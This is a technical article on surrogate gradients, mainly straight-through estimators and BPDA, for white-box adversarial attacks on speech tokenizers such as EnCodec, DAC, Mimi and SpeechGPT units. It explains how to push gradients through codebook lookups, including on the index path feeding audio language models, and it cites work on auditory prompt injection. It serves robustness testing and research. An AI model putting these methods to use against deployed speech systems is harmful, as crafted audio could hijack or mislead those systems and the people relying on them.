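# Surrogate gradients for adversarial attacks on vector-quantized speech tokenizers

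## Where the gradient stops in a speech tokenizer

A speech tokenizer converts a recording of speech into a sequence of integers called tokens. Large language models work on sequences drawn from a fixed vocabulary, so a tokenizer lets developers give them sound in the same form as text. Many tokenizers are part of a neural audio codec, a network trained to compress audio and then reconstruct it.

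Models that take speech as input are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a recording to cause the model to make a mistake. These changes are usually computed by following the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if each sample of the recording changed slightly. A tokenizer blocks the gradient because it replaces continuous values with the nearest entry on a fixed list. A slight change in the recording usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient that arrives back at the recording is zero. Attackers, and researchers who test models for robustness, therefore use a surrogate gradient, a made-up derivative that replaces the true one where it is zero or undefined.

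The choice of surrogate affects what can be concluded from a failed attack. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* that an attack on a codec can fail because the codec removed the perturbation or because it merely obstructed the optimization. The system is robust only in the first case.

### From waveform to tokens

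The survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon et al., 2025) divides a typical tokenizer into three parts. An encoder turns the waveform into a series of vectors, one for each short slice of time, or frame. A quantizer replaces each vector with an entry from a codebook, a fixed list of vectors called codewords, and records the entry's position in the list. A decoder, if the tokenizer has one, rebuilds the waveform from the codewords.

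One example is EnCodec, the codec introduced in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022). At 24 kHz, one second of speech is 24,000 samples. Four layers of the encoder shorten the signal by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, or 320 in all, which leaves 75 frames. Each frame is a vector of 128 numbers, according to *EnCodecMAE* (2023), and these vectors are the pre-quantization embeddings. The encoder also contains recurrent layers, which carry information forward in time. An embedding therefore also depends on audio before the 320 samples it nominally covers, and an attacker can influence it by changing that earlier audio.

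Every step up to this point is a network layer with an ordinary derivative. The next step is a lookup, in which the quantizer compares each of the 75 embeddings with the 1,024 codewords in its first codebook and keeps the index of the closest. EnCodec repeats the lookup with further codebooks, and with eight in total, the second of speech becomes 600 integers of 10 bits each. A language model can take these integers as input just as it takes text tokens. *Neural audio codecs* (Volhejn, 2025), a tutorial from the research lab Kyutai, does this in the simplest way, placing all eight tokens of one frame before those of the next.

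### Nearest-codeword assignment

Write $z$ for an embedding and $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for the codewords. The deployed tokenizer computes

$$k(z) = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - c_j \rVert^2, \qquad Q(z) = c_{k(z)}.$$

The integer $k(z)$ is the token, and the vector $Q(z)$ is its codeword. The rule that maps $z$ to both is called the hard assignment. Some attacks replace it with blended assignments.

The rule cuts the embedding space into cells, one per codeword. The points equally far from two codewords form a flat wall halfway between them, and the cell of $c_k$ is the region on the near side of all its walls. If $z$ lies in the cell of $c_k$, its distance to the wall shared with $c_j$ is

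$$m_j(z) = \frac{\lVert z - c_j \rVert^2 - \lVert z - c_k \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert c_j - c_k \rVert}.$$

The smallest of these distances over all $j$ is how far the embedding must move before its token changes. Any shorter move leaves $Q(z)$ unchanged, so the derivative of $Q$ inside a cell is a zero matrix. The derivative does not exist on a wall, where the output jumps from one codeword to another. The walls have no volume, so an embedding practically never lands on one, which is why Prescott and colleagues describe the quantization step as having zero gradient almost everywhere.

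Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. For a loss $L$ that depends on the codeword $q = Q(z)$ of a frame, the gradient at the waveform $x$ is

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_q L .$$

The right-hand factor gives the direction in which the attacker should move the codeword, and the left-hand factor describes how the embedding changes with the waveform. Both can be large and informative, but the product is zero because the middle factor is zero.

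Developers face the same zero gradient when they train a tokenizer, because the lookup lies between the encoder's weights and the loss. Mousavi and colleagues list three workarounds: copying the gradient across the quantizer, softening the assignment and gradually hardening it, and a sampling method called Gumbel-softmax. All three are also used as attack surrogates. During training the encoder can adapt to the approximation, but during an attack the weights are frozen and only the sound can change. Developers also often train with a commitment loss, a penalty that pulls each embedding towards its codeword. This probably makes attacks harder, because an embedding close to its codeword tends to be further from the boundary where the nearest codeword changes.

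### Quantizers in current use

All the quantizers described here have a zero derivative, but they differ in the shape of their cells, the number of tokens they produce per frame, and what else changes when one token flips.

| Tokenizer | Quantizer | Frames per second | Codebooks × entries | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT's units | k-means | 50 | 1 × 1,000 | at most 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | single codebook | 12.5 | 1 × 16,384 | 12.5 |
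| CosyVoice 3 | finite scalar | 25 | 1 × 6,561 | 25 |
| EnCodec (24 kHz) | residual | 75 | up to 32 × 1,024 | up to 2,400 |
| DAC (44.1 kHz) | residual | 86 | 9 × 1,024 | 774 |
| Mimi, as used in Moshi | one plain, seven residual | 12.5 | 8 × 2,048 | 100 |

The oldest design in the table adds a quantizer to a finished model. *SpeechGPT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled speech, and groups its internal vectors with k-means clustering, using the cluster centres as codewords. It then merges each run of identical units into one token, which adds a second discontinuity after the lookup. If a perturbation flips the middle unit in a run of three, the language model receives three tokens instead of one, which shifts every later token by two positions.

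GLM-4-Voice, a spoken chatbot from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, has a single-codebook quantizer inside a speech recognizer. In *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) inserted a pooling layer into the Whisper recognizer, put a codebook after it, and trained the whole network to transcribe speech. The pooling layer averages groups of frames, which reduces the rate from 50 frames per second to 12.5, and they enlarged the codebook to make up for some of the lost information. With 16,384 entries, each token carries 14 bits, which gives the 175 bits per second that Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) report in *GLM-4-Voice*.

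A single codebook soon becomes impractical when the aim is to rebuild the sound faithfully. The example in *SoundStream* (2021), which introduced residual vector quantization (RVQ) to neural audio codecs, is a codec with 6,000 bits per second and 75 frames. That allows 80 bits per frame, and one codebook would need $2^{80}$ entries to use them. RVQ splits the work among a chain of codebooks, each of which quantizes the error left by the one before:

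$$r_1 = z, \qquad q_i = Q_i(r_i), \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i - q_i, \qquad \hat z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i .$$

Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries provide the same 80 bits. As the chain gets longer, $\hat z$ follows $z$ more closely, in smaller steps, though each step is still flat. The subtraction passes a derivative of one from each residual to the next, but every $q_i$ has a derivative of zero, so their sum does too.

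A flip early in the chain is likely to change the frame's later tokens too. For example, if the first token changes from codeword $a$ to codeword $b$, the residual passed to the second codebook changes by $a - b$. A flip at the last level changes only that token and a little of the detail.

Two codecs in the table depart from the plain recipe in ways that matter to an attacker. DAC, described in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2023), projects each vector into a space of as few as 8 dimensions before the lookup and scales both the projection and the codewords to unit length. Only the direction of the projected vector then decides the token, so a perturbation that changes only its length has no effect. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) reports that the quantizer in Mimi, Kyutai's codec,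 applies one plain codebook and a seven-level RVQ side by side to the same 512-dimensional embedding. Unlike a first-level flip in EnCodec, a flip in Mimi's plain codebook therefore does not disturb the residuals of the other seven. Mimi's developers trained the plain codebook to follow WavLM, a speech model whose representations are useful for analysing speech, while the other seven carry acoustic detail.

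Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) has no learned codebook. As *Robust Residual Finite Scalar Quantization for Neural Compression* (2025) explains, it rounds each coordinate of a short vector to one of a few fixed levels, and the codebook is every combination of those levels. *PilotTTS* (2026), a speech-synthesis system, reuses the FSQ tokenizer of an earlier system, CosyVoice 3. The tokenizer projects each frame down to $D$ dimensions, rounds every coordinate to a whole number between $-K$ and $K$, and combines the results into one integer, much like the digits of a number in base $2K+1$. The codebook has $(2K+1)^D = 6{,}561$ entries, the size that three levels in each of eight dimensions would give. The cells are boxes with boundaries at the half-integers, so the attacker knows exactly where the boundaries are and can change the token by pushing one coordinate across one of them. Rounding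 is constant between boundaries, so its gradient there is zero, as it is for a codebook lookup.

FSQ and similar fixed codebooks are gaining ground, but *BiMTokenizer* (2026) finds that speech codecs still rely largely on learned codebooks, single or residual.

### Two paths after the lookup

The lookup produces a codeword and an integer, and systems differ in which one they pass on. That choice determines what kind of gradient the quantizer receives from later stages.

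On the vector path, the codeword is passed to the next network. EnCodec's decoder, for example, receives the sum of the chosen codewords and turns it into sound. Prescott and colleagues study a longer vector path, in which a codec rebuilds the audio and a speech recognizer then transcribes the rebuilt version. The loss on a vector path is a smooth function of $\hat z$, so backpropagation gives a gradient with one number for each coordinate of the embedding. This gradient is in the same space as $z$, but applying it to $z$ still needs a justification.

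On the index path, the language model receives only the integer index of each speech token, not the codebook vector. For SpeechGPT, for example, Zhang and colleagues added one new word per speech unit to the vocabulary of LLaMA, a text model. Each new word got a row of random numbers in the embedding table, where the model looks up the vectors for its input tokens, and training then adjusted these rows. GLM-4-Voice extends its vocabulary in a similar way, and Moshi, Kyutai's spoken-dialogue model, takes in Mimi's eight tokens every 80 milliseconds, as *RetroThinker* (2026) describes.

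Backpropagation through the language model reaches the embedding row and gives a gradient $g$ there. Suppose the choice of token is written as a vector $y$ with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 elsewhere, so that the model's input is $\sum_j y_j E_j$, where $E_j$ is row $j$ of the table. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j} = E_j \cdot g .$$

The attacker gets one score for every token in the speech vocabulary, a rough estimate of how the loss would change if a little of that token's row in the language model's table were mixed in. The scores do not show how to reach a token from the current embedding. That depends on distances in the codebook, which have no built-in connection to the language model's table, so two neighbouring codewords may have rows that are far apart. The two spaces also generally have different numbers of dimensions, so $g$ cannot be carried over directly to $z$.

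The same tokenizer can be on either path, depending on how it is used. During training, the codewords of GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer fed the rest of the Whisper network, which is the vector path. In the chatbot, the tokenizer outputs indices instead. EnCodec's small optional language model, used for further compression, also reads indices, through its own embedding tables. An evaluator therefore has to check which path the attacked system uses and cannot infer it from the tokenizer's name.

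*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between audio models that take discrete tokens, models that take continuous features, and hybrids that take both. Models that take continuous features skip the codebook lookup, so the true gradient reaches the waveform and no surrogate is necessary. In a hybrid, the true gradient reaches the waveform only through the continuous features.

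### The attack as an optimization problem

These attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and the weights, including the codebooks, and can run backpropagation through any part that allows it. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that many providers publish their models' weights. The assumption holds automatically for developers testing their own models.

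Let $T$ be the tokenizer, $f$ the model behind it and $\delta$ the perturbation added to a recording $x$. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta} \; L\big(f(T(x+\delta))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every sample } i .$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model does what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, it measures how far the model's output is from a chosen output, while in an untargeted attack it is the negative of the model's usual training loss, so minimizing it makes the model more wrong. The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. Some attacks first search for a token sequence and then fit a waveform to it.

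Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for the problem as written. Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against it, and returns any sample that has left the allowed range to the nearest permitted value:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

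This version uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every sample with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. Prescott and colleagues start from random noise within the perturbation bound and run 100 iterations with $\alpha = \varepsilon/40$, enough for a sample to cross the full range the bound allows. They also clip the perturbed waveform to the valid range for audio.

Their measurements without any codec show how much a working gradient helps an attack. On clean speech, Whisper had a word error rate of 5.25%. Random noise with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a thousandth of the recording's peak level, left it at 5.21%, while PGD with the same bound raised it to 38.46%. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the error rate was 6.14% with noise and 95.52% with PGD. Noise and PGD had similar effects on measured sound quality, so the difference in error rate comes from the direction of the change.

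With a hard quantizer in the pipeline and no surrogate, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is zero. Its sign is also zero, so the update never changes $\delta$, and after 100 iterations the perturbation is still the random noise it started as. Anyone who ran a robustness test this way would be measuring tolerance to random noise and mistaking it for resistance to attack.

### A toy case

A one-dimensional example makes it possible to compare surrogates by hand. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for the purpose, and describes no real tokenizer. The codebook has two codewords, 0 and 1, and the wall between their cells is at 0.5. The encoder has produced the embedding $h = 0.3$. The rest of the model is a loss that depends on the quantized value $q$:

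$$L(q) = 1 + 2q - 2.8q^2 .$$

The hard token is 0, since 0.3 is closer to 0 than to 1, and the loss is $L(0) = 1$. Token 1 would lower the loss to $L(1) = 0.2$, but the attacker has to raise $h$ by a little over 0.2 to reach that token.

As a function of the embedding $h$, the loss is a step function, equal to 1 below 0.5 and 0.2 above. Its true derivative at $h = 0.3$ is zero, so gradient descent leaves $h$ unchanged. A useful surrogate has to be negative there, so that descent raises $h$. Between the two codewords, the loss formula gives values that the real system never produces. The loss first rises to about 1.36 near $q = 0.36$, then falls towards 0.2, so the sign of a surrogate can depend on where along this curve it takes the slope.

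## Straight-through estimators: copying the gradient across the codebook

The simplest surrogate leaves the lookup out of the backward pass. The tokenizer picks the nearest codeword as usual, and the rest of the model computes its loss from that codeword. Backpropagation then copies the gradient at the codeword onto the embedding unchanged. Researchers call this the straight-through estimator (STE). With $h$ for the pre-quantization embedding, as in the toy case, it fits in one line:

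$$q = h + \mathrm{sg}\big[Q(h) - h\big].$$

The operator sg, short for stop-gradient, returns its argument in the forward pass and counts as a constant in the backward pass. Going forward, the two copies of $h$ cancel and $q$ equals $Q(h)$, so the later stages receive the real codeword. Going backward, the bracket contributes nothing, and the derivative of $q$ with respect to $h$ is the identity matrix $I$. The zero matrix that blocked the gradient disappears from the chain:

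$$\nabla_x L \approx \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_q L .$$

### Origins in training

The name "straight-through estimator" comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), which credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and his colleagues wanted to train neurons that output only 0 or 1. The estimator computes the gradient for such a neuron as if its threshold were the identity function. They compared it with three other methods on handwritten digits, in a network where 2,000 of these neurons switched other units on and off. It had the lowest test error, 1.39%, against 1.87% to 1.96% for the others. Multiplying the copied gradient by the slope of a smooth curve gave worse results than plain copying.

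van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, applied the idea to codebooks. Their VQ-VAE is an autoencoder with a learned codebook between the encoder and the decoder. They justify copying by the fact that the encoder's output and the decoder's input share the same $D$-dimensional space, so a gradient at the decoder's input carries useful information about how the encoder's output should change. They also note that the copied gradient can push an embedding far enough to change its codeword in the next forward pass. For an attacker, that change is the whole purpose. The method is still standard: *Generative Models* (2026) presents gradient copying as the natural way to train an autoencoder with a codebook.

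Released code often contains the estimator already. SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, includes a version of DAC's quantizer that applies the formula above right after the lookup, so backpropagating through it gives a straight-through gradient by default. fairseq, a library from Meta, writes the step in its k-means quantizer as $\mathrm{sg}[Q(h)] + (h - \mathrm{sg}[h])$. The bracket is exactly zero in the forward pass, which avoids the small rounding error that adding and subtracting $h$ can leave. A different SpeechBrain function for vector quantization raises an error if the user requests a gradient, and its documentation points to a separate straight-through version. A zero gradient is harder to notice than an error, so it is worth checking what gradient the quantizer returns before starting an attack.

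### What the copied gradient measures

If $h$ lies in the cell of codeword $c_k$, the copied gradient is the slope of the loss at $c_k$. It contains no information about where the other codewords lie or what the loss is there. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* that it also doesn't depend on where $h$ lies within the cell. An embedding near the cell's boundary therefore gets the same update as one at the codeword.

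The toy case shows how this can go wrong. The loss is $L(q) = 1 + 2q - 2.8q^2$, so its slope is $2 - 5.6q$. The embedding $h = 0.3$ has the codeword 0, where the slope is $+2$. Gradient descent therefore lowers $h$, although token 1, on the other side of the boundary at 0.5, has a lower loss. A step of 0.1 moves the embedding to 0.2, but the codeword and slope stay the same. Every later step therefore goes in the same direction, and the attack never reaches token 1.

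Whether the estimator points the right way depends on the distance between codewords and on how sharply the loss curves. Let $g = \nabla L(c_k)$ and let $d = c_j - c_k$ be the step to another codeword. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $M$ per unit of distance, then

$$L(c_j) - L(c_k) \;\le\; g \cdot d + \tfrac{M}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the change that the copied gradient predicts, and the second bounds the error in that prediction. Halving the distance halves the predicted change but divides the error bound by four. With a dense codebook and a smooth loss, a flip that the gradient predicts will lower the loss usually does. In the toy case, the predicted change for token 1 is $+2$ and the curvature contributes $-2.8$, so the real change is $-0.8$.

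A denser codebook would not lead the toy attack to token 1 either. With codewords every 0.1, the embedding 0.3 has its own codeword, where the slope is $+0.32$. The neighbour at 0.2 has a lower loss (1.288 against 1.348), so the estimator gives the correct direction for the next step. Descent then continues to 0, where it stops in a local minimum. A denser codebook removes the error that the quantizer causes, but not local minima in the loss itself.

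For any codebook, a step against $g$ never ends at a codeword with a worse linear prediction than the current one. Suppose the step moves the embedding $h$ from the cell of $c_k$ into the cell of $c_j$. Because $h$ was at least as close to $c_k$ as to $c_j$, and the new point is at least as close to $c_j$ as to $c_k$, we have $g \cdot (c_j - c_k) \le 0$. This guarantee assumes that the attacker can move the embedding freely. A real attacker changes the waveform, and the encoder turns that change into a movement of the embedding that is usually not parallel to $g$, so the embedding may cross other cell walls.

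On the vector path, these conditions favour deep residual quantizers. With many codebooks, the summed codewords follow the embedding in small steps, so treating the quantizer as the identity is nearly accurate. A single codebook covers the same space with far fewer points, so each change of codeword moves the output further and the linear prediction should be less reliable.

### Bias and attempts to reduce it

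Bengio and colleagues call the estimator clearly biased, meaning that its average over many random samples differs from the true gradient. They say it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this is no longer guaranteed with more hidden layers. *MuProp* (2015) calls it biased but low-variance, and reports that an unbiased estimator did significantly better on certain tasks. For codebooks, *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) accepts biased gradients for the encoder because training works anyway.

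*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) helps to locate the bias by separating two meanings of "straight-through". The first is a method that crudely replaces a derivative with a constant. The second is an estimator for random binary neurons that uses a slope to approximate the difference between the losses at the two outputs. The paper also shows that a surrogate derivative can approximate the true gradient of a network with random noise.

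In the toy case, suppose we add noise to $h$, spread evenly between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. For $h$ between 0 and 1, the quantizer then outputs 1 with probability $h$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected output is $h$. Its derivative is exactly 1, so the straight-through derivative is correct on average for the quantized value itself.

The expected loss, however, is $(1-h)\cdot 1 + h \cdot 0.2 = 1 - 0.8h$, and its slope of $-0.8$ would lead the attacker to token 1. The straight-through gradient is $+2$ when the noisy token is 0 and $-3.6$ when it is 1. At $h = 0.3$ its average is $0.7 \cdot 2 - 0.3 \cdot 3.6 = +0.32$, which still has the wrong sign. Averaging over noise reduces the variance of the gradient but not its bias, because each sample uses a slope in place of the difference between the two tokens' losses.

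The estimator computes the gradient at the codeword and applies it at the embedding, so the distance between them is another source of error. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* traces unstable training mainly to a mismatch between the distributions of embeddings and codewords. It proposes transforming the codewords to bring the distributions closer, and an alternating optimization to reduce the gradient error. An attacker cannot retrain the codebook, and may well make the mismatch worse by pushing embeddings into regions that are rare in normal speech.

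Fifty and colleagues examine three replacements that use the position of $h$ within its cell. The rotation trick treats the quantizer as a rotation $R$ that turns $h$ into the direction of $q$, followed by a rescaling to the length of $q$. Both count as constants in the backward pass, which gives

$$\nabla_h L = \frac{\lVert q \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}\, R^{\top} \nabla_q L .$$

The rotation trick preserves the angle between the gradient and the vector it acts on, whereas straight-through copying preserves the gradient's own direction and length. With the rotation trick, embeddings in the same cell receive different updates. In one training experiment on images, it raised codebook usage from 2% to 27% and reduced quantization error by two orders of magnitude.

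The other two replacements estimate the gradient at $h$ itself. One adds a curvature correction, $\nabla_q L + (\nabla_q^2 L)(h - q)$. The other runs the model a second time with the raw embedding in place of the codeword and takes the exact gradient there. Both performed poorly in training. Fifty and colleagues suggest that the encoder then learns as if it belonged to an ordinary autoencoder, which tends to overfit, while the decoder still learns from quantized input. That explanation does not apply to an attack, where all weights are frozen, so the ranking from training may not hold.

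None of the three methods makes the toy attack succeed. The rotation trick multiplies the gradient by $\lVert q \rVert / \lVert h \rVert = 0$, because the current codeword is at the origin, so the embedding stops moving. If both codewords and the embedding were shifted up by 1, the factor would be $1/1.3$ and the gradient would be about $+1.54$. The trick's gradient thus depends on where the origin is, even though the tokens do not. The curvature correction and the second pass both give $2 - 5.6 \cdot 0.3 = +0.32$. They would help an embedding that started at 0.4, where they give $-0.24$ while the straight-through gradient remains $+2$. Fifty and colleagues developed these methods for training. The attacks on speech models by Prescott and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues use other surrogates.

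### The attacker's general form

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this training technique into an attack. Their backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) works on any network with a layer $f^i$ that has no useful derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function $g$ with $g(x) \approx f^i(x)$, then uses the real layer in the forward pass and the derivative of $g$ in the backward pass. The straight-through estimator is the case $g(x) = x$. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a toolbox for attacks, provides BPDA as a wrapper around any defence and uses the identity function as its example.

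When the real layer stays in the forward pass, the attack computes the deployed system's loss, so a poor surrogate can make an attack fail but cannot make a failed attack look successful. The later layers' gradient is also computed at an input they really receive. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. BPDA often needs more iterations than ordinary gradient descent because each step is slightly wrong.

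They tested their methods on nine defences for image classifiers from a 2018 conference. Seven relied on blocking or distorting the gradient, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Two of the defeated methods, JPEG compression and reducing the number of bits per pixel, are effectively quantizers, and the identity function was a sufficient surrogate for both. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model. BPDA succeeded against it in only 45% of cases, so a plausible approximation does not guarantee a strong attack.

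### Around the quantizer or around the whole codec

On the vector path, an attacker can put the identity in two places. Let $J_E$ and $J_D$ be the matrices of derivatives of the encoder and decoder, and $\hat x$ the rebuilt waveform that the recognizer receives. The two choices are

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_E^{\top} J_D^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat x} L \quad \text{(quantizer only)}, \qquad \nabla_x L \approx \nabla_{\hat x} L \quad \text{(whole codec)}.$$

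The encoder and decoder are ordinary networks with exact derivatives. Treating the whole codec as an identity in the backward pass discards those derivatives and keeps only the recognizer's gradient, evaluated at the reconstructed audio. This assumes that a small change to an input sample reappears in the same output sample.

EnCodec cannot satisfy that assumption in every direction. Its encoder reduces each second of audio from 24,000 samples to 9,600 numbers, so at least 14,400 independent directions of change leave the embeddings unaffected, to a first approximation. A gradient that passes back through the encoder has no component in those directions, but a gradient copied around the codec may have a large one. The attacker then wastes effort on changes that never reach the quantizer.

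Copying gradients sample by sample makes even less sense for codecs that preserve the words but not the exact waveform. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, the rebuilt recording had the same spoken content, but its waveform was quite different and its intonation had changed.

Attackers use the wider identity because it takes little compute and requires no access to the defence's internals. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the same shortcut for defences that clean an image with a diffusion model. Exact gradients through the diffusion model take a lot of time and memory, so the attack treats the whole cleaning process as the identity when computing the gradient.

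Prescott and colleagues treat the whole codec as an identity function in the backward pass. They combine this with expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over randomly altered copies of the input, here eight with slight Gaussian noise. The attack was weak against speech codecs, but that result does not show how well the same approximation would work on the quantizer alone.

The wider identity can't be used on the index path, because the tokenizer outputs a list of integers and there is no rebuilt waveform to copy a gradient from.

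### When the model reads only the index

The narrower identity also fails on the index path, for a different reason. The language model's embeddings and $h$ do not lie in a shared space, which the argument of van den Oord and colleagues requires. The gradient $g$ at a row of the embedding table generally has a different width from $h$, so it cannot be copied across. Even if the widths matched, corresponding coordinates of $g$ and $h$ would be unrelated.

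The choice of token offers a way around the mismatch, because both sides can describe it with $K$ numbers, one per codeword. Let $y$ be the one-hot vector with a 1 for the chosen token. Let $s(h)$ be a vector of $K$ weights that add up to 1 and change smoothly with $h$, with larger weights for nearer codewords. The straight-through step now acts on these vectors:

$$\tilde y = s(h) + \mathrm{sg}\big[y - s(h)\big], \qquad \nabla_h L = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top} u, \qquad u_j = E_j \cdot g .$$

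In the forward pass, $\tilde y$ equals $y$, so the language model receives one real token. In the backward pass, the score $u_j$ estimates how mixing in token $j$ would change the loss, and the derivative of $s$ converts these scores into a direction in the codebook's space. Distances between codewords enter the calculation through $s$, so the language model's table and the codebook don't need to share coordinates.

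*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this construction to choose which of several random reactions happens next in a simulation. The simulation remains exact because the forward pass uses the hard choice. The gradient is biased, but the paper reports that it is effective for optimization in all its applications.

The one-hot step solves the width problem, but the gradient still comes from the current token. In the toy case, token 0 has score 0 and token 1 has score $2 \cdot 1 = 2$, because the slope at the current codeword is $+2$. Raising $h$ increases the weight of token 1, so the surrogate gradient is positive and descent again lowers $h$.

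Attacking a tokenizer that merges repeated units, such as SpeechGPT's, requires a further assumption. The scores refer to the merged sequence, so the attacker has to hold the boundaries of each run fixed in the backward pass. The gradient therefore omits the effect of splitting a run and shifting all later tokens, although the loss computed in the forward pass includes it.

### Straight-through steps in a residual chain

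In RVQ, the position of the identity determines both the size of the gradient and the tokens that contribute to it. Write $r_1 = h$ and give each stage its own straight-through step,

$$\tilde q_i = r_i + \mathrm{sg}\big[Q_i(r_i) - r_i\big], \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde q_i}{\partial r_i} = I .$$

The gradient depends on whether backpropagation goes through the subtraction that produces each residual. If it does, $r_{i+1} = r_i - \tilde q_i$ has the derivative $I - I = 0$ with respect to $r_i$, so the second and all later residuals do not depend on $h$ in the backward pass. The summed codewords have the derivative $I$ with respect to $h$, all of it from the first stage.

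If the code detaches the subtracted codeword, so that $r_{i+1} = r_i - \mathrm{sg}[\tilde q_i]$, the derivative from one residual to the next is $I$. Each of the $N$ stages then contributes $I$, so the sum is $N I$. Detaching the entire residual would instead cut off all stages after the first, leaving a sum of $I$.

The simplest option is to place one identity around the whole stack instead of handling each stage separately. This gives $q = h + \mathrm{sg}[\sum_i Q_i(r_i) - h]$, whose surrogate Jacobian with respect to $h$ is also $I$.

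| Position of the identity | Derivative of the summed codewords | Tokens that send a gradient back on the index path |
|---|---|---|
| Around the whole stack | $I$ | none |
| At each stage, gradients flow through the subtraction | $I$, all from stage one | the first |
| At each stage, subtracted codeword detached | $N I$ | all $N$ |

The three options are nearly interchangeable on the vector path. The decoder receives only the sum, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a factor of $N$ has no effect. The factor does matter when the loss has another term that bypasses the quantizer, because the quantized part then gets $N$ times the weight.

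These versions give different gradients on the index path, where the language model takes each token as a separate input and a one-hot step at each stage replaces $\tilde q_i$. An identity around the whole stack returns no gradient, because it links $h$ to the sum of the codewords, which is not an input to the language model. If gradients flow through the subtraction, the attacker gets a gradient from the first token only, while the detached version returns one from every level.

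The detached version also describes the residuals correctly while the first token stays the same. In that case, $r_2 = h - c$ for a fixed codeword $c$, so the second residual moves exactly as far as $h$ does. The attached version treats the first codeword as absorbing the entire movement, but the codeword does not move while $h$ stays inside its cell. Once an early token flips, every later residual jumps and the detached gradients become outdated.

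Mimi is a partial exception. Its plain codebook and the first level of its seven-level RVQ both take the embedding directly as input, so two tokens per frame pass a gradient back even when gradients flow through the residual subtraction.

Released code gives some indication of which version developers use. A test in Meta's AudioCraft library passes random numbers through an RVQ with eight codebooks, backpropagates the sum of the outputs and requires the gradient at every input to be 1. The detached version would give 8 and fail, while the other two would pass. An evaluator can run the same check on any RVQ in a few lines of code, then distinguish the remaining two versions by backpropagating from the first codeword alone. The resulting gradient is zero with one identity around the whole stack and nonzero with an identity at each stage.

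DAC needs its own calculation, because each stage projects its input down to a few dimensions before the lookup and back up afterwards. In SpeechBrain's version, the straight-through step sits between these two projections. The derivative of a stage is therefore the product of the two projection matrices, $A_i$, in place of $I$. If gradients flow through the subtraction, each residual has the derivative $I - A_i$ with respect to the one before, and the sum has the derivative

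$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial h} = I - (I - A_N)\cdots(I - A_1).$$

Later stages now contribute because the first stage passes on whatever its projection leaves out. With 8 dimensions per stage, nine stages can transmit at most 72 independent directions of the embedding. The copied gradient can also have a component parallel to the projected vector. Moving along this component changes only the vector's length, which has no effect on the stage's own token.

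### Rounding in scalar quantizers

For finite scalar quantization, the estimator replaces the derivative of rounding with 1 in each coordinate:

$$q = h + \mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{round}(h) - h\big].$$

The geometry is simpler than in a learned codebook. The sign of each gradient entry determines whether to raise or lower that coordinate, and the next level in that direction is one unit away. The random-noise interpretation also applies to rounding. If uniform noise one unit wide is added to $h$ before rounding, the expected rounded value is $h$, except near the ends of the range. However, the levels are still coarse. With three levels per coordinate, the only values are $-1$, 0 and 1, and a one-unit step can easily exceed the range in which the slope of the loss is informative.

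On the index path, the regular grid allows a more direct surrogate than general soft weights. Raising or lowering one coordinate by one level gives a known token, so the attacker can look up that token's score $u_j$ and compare it with the current token's. In a codebook with eight coordinates, at most 16 comparisons per frame cover all one-level changes. The scores are linear estimates, so these comparisons have the same bias as the one-hot step.

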